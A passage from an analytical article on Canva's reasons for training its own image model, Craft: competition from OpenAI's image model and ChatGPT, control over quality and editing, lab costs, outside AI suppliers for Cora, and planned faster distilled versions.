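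But if saving money had been Craft's only purpose, Canva might have waited for the cheaper versions. It launched the full model while two faster ones, Craft-fast and Craft-ultrafast, were still in development. Engineers need a finished model before they can distil it, so the full model had to be built first. Canva could still have held it back until the faster versions were ready, but chose to release it and publicize its rank for image quality.

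### Quality, control and editing

Canva had a competitive reason to want a better image model. In April 2026 OpenAI released an image model that was better at making useful designs such as posters, and in the following months Canva noticed more of its users turning to ChatGPT. The Information's *Canva Hits AI Speedbump on Costs, ChatGPT Competition* (Weinberg and Palazzolo, 2026) attributes this to a single anonymous person with knowledge of the situation. The report fits Craft well, though, because Craft has a planning stage for layout and lettering, which a company might build if it were losing poster-makers to a chatbot.

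Cost doesn't explain that design, because a planning model adds computation to every image. A company that only wanted cheaper images would more likely have distilled a model it already owned. According to 송태섭, Startup Daily raised the same competitive threat in its coverage of Craft, asking whether people who can make an ad in the chatbot they already use will keep paying for a design subscription. If they won't, a good image model could be worth its price to Canva even if it doesn't lower the cost per image.

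Canva could have responded to this competition by using OpenAI's model. It would then have paid a rival for every picture and offered customers the same pictures they could get from ChatGPT. Canva said Craft gives it more control over quality, speed and cost. For example, it can decide which faults to fix first.

Other companies have also built models for their own products. 董 reported that Figma was investing more in its own models and had begun combining them with frontier models in its AI agent. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, trained an image model called Canvas. *Building Pinterest Canvas, a text-to-image foundation model* (2024) describes fine-tuning the model to create new backgrounds for products without changing the products themselves. A shop can't advertise a lamp with a picture in which the model has redrawn the base, and a company that owns the model can train it specifically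 to avoid this.

Canva's equivalent requirement is that people can edit the results, since they rarely accept the first version of a design. *Canva's Cameron Adams* points out that a result produced in one go is hard to edit, adapt and reuse.

Editing better explains why Canva built the Canva Design Model, which has separate layers, than why it built Craft. Canva didn't need Craft for editing, because Magic Layers can split a supplier's flat picture into layers. But owning Craft gives Canva access to the plan behind each image, which a supplier would be unlikely to provide.

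### What Canva still pays for

Training Craft also created expenses that a customer of OpenAI or Google wouldn't have. Startup Daily observed that an in-house model gives Canva more control over costs but that development and computing remain large expenses. If each of the 100 researchers in Canva's lab costs US$300,000 a year, which is a guess, the lab's annual payroll is US$30 million. At the invented saving of 2.5 cents an image, Canva's users would have to generate 1.2 billion images a year to cover that payroll. The savings from Craft don't have to cover all of it, because the researchers work on several models, but Canva also has to pay for the GPUs they use.

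Canva still pays outside labs. Obrecht told Gordon in December that Cora uses frontier models from other companies as well as Canva's own, but he didn't name them. OpenAI, Google and Runway have supplied Canva at some point, but no report establishes which of them supply Cora, or whether Canva still buys any images now that it has Craft. The outside models in Cora are probably mostly language models, since Obrecht also said the AI labs have the "intelligence layer" that Canva wants to join to its own editing tools.

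Canva has also changed how it charges for AI. It now sells higher-priced subscriptions to people who use AI heavily, and credit packs from US$10. Both make revenue rise with use, as costs do, and would help even if Canva had never trained a model. Cora also suggests templates made by people at the start of a task, and Canva pays the creator from its royalty fund when a user picks one. Starting from a template could reduce how much generation a design needs, though Canva presents it as a way to guide the design.

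Craft-fast and Craft-ultrafast are the parts of the plan that would most directly affect the cost of images. 久遠 gives no price, release date or speed for either, but a model that needs fewer steps should be quicker and cheaper to run. Canva could then use the fast versions for free accounts and rough drafts and keep the full model for finished work. In April, Obrecht said Canva was exploring how to run some AI on customers' own devices, where Canva wouldn't pay for the computing. A distilled model might suit this if it were small enough, but reducing the number of steps doesn't by itself make a model smaller.
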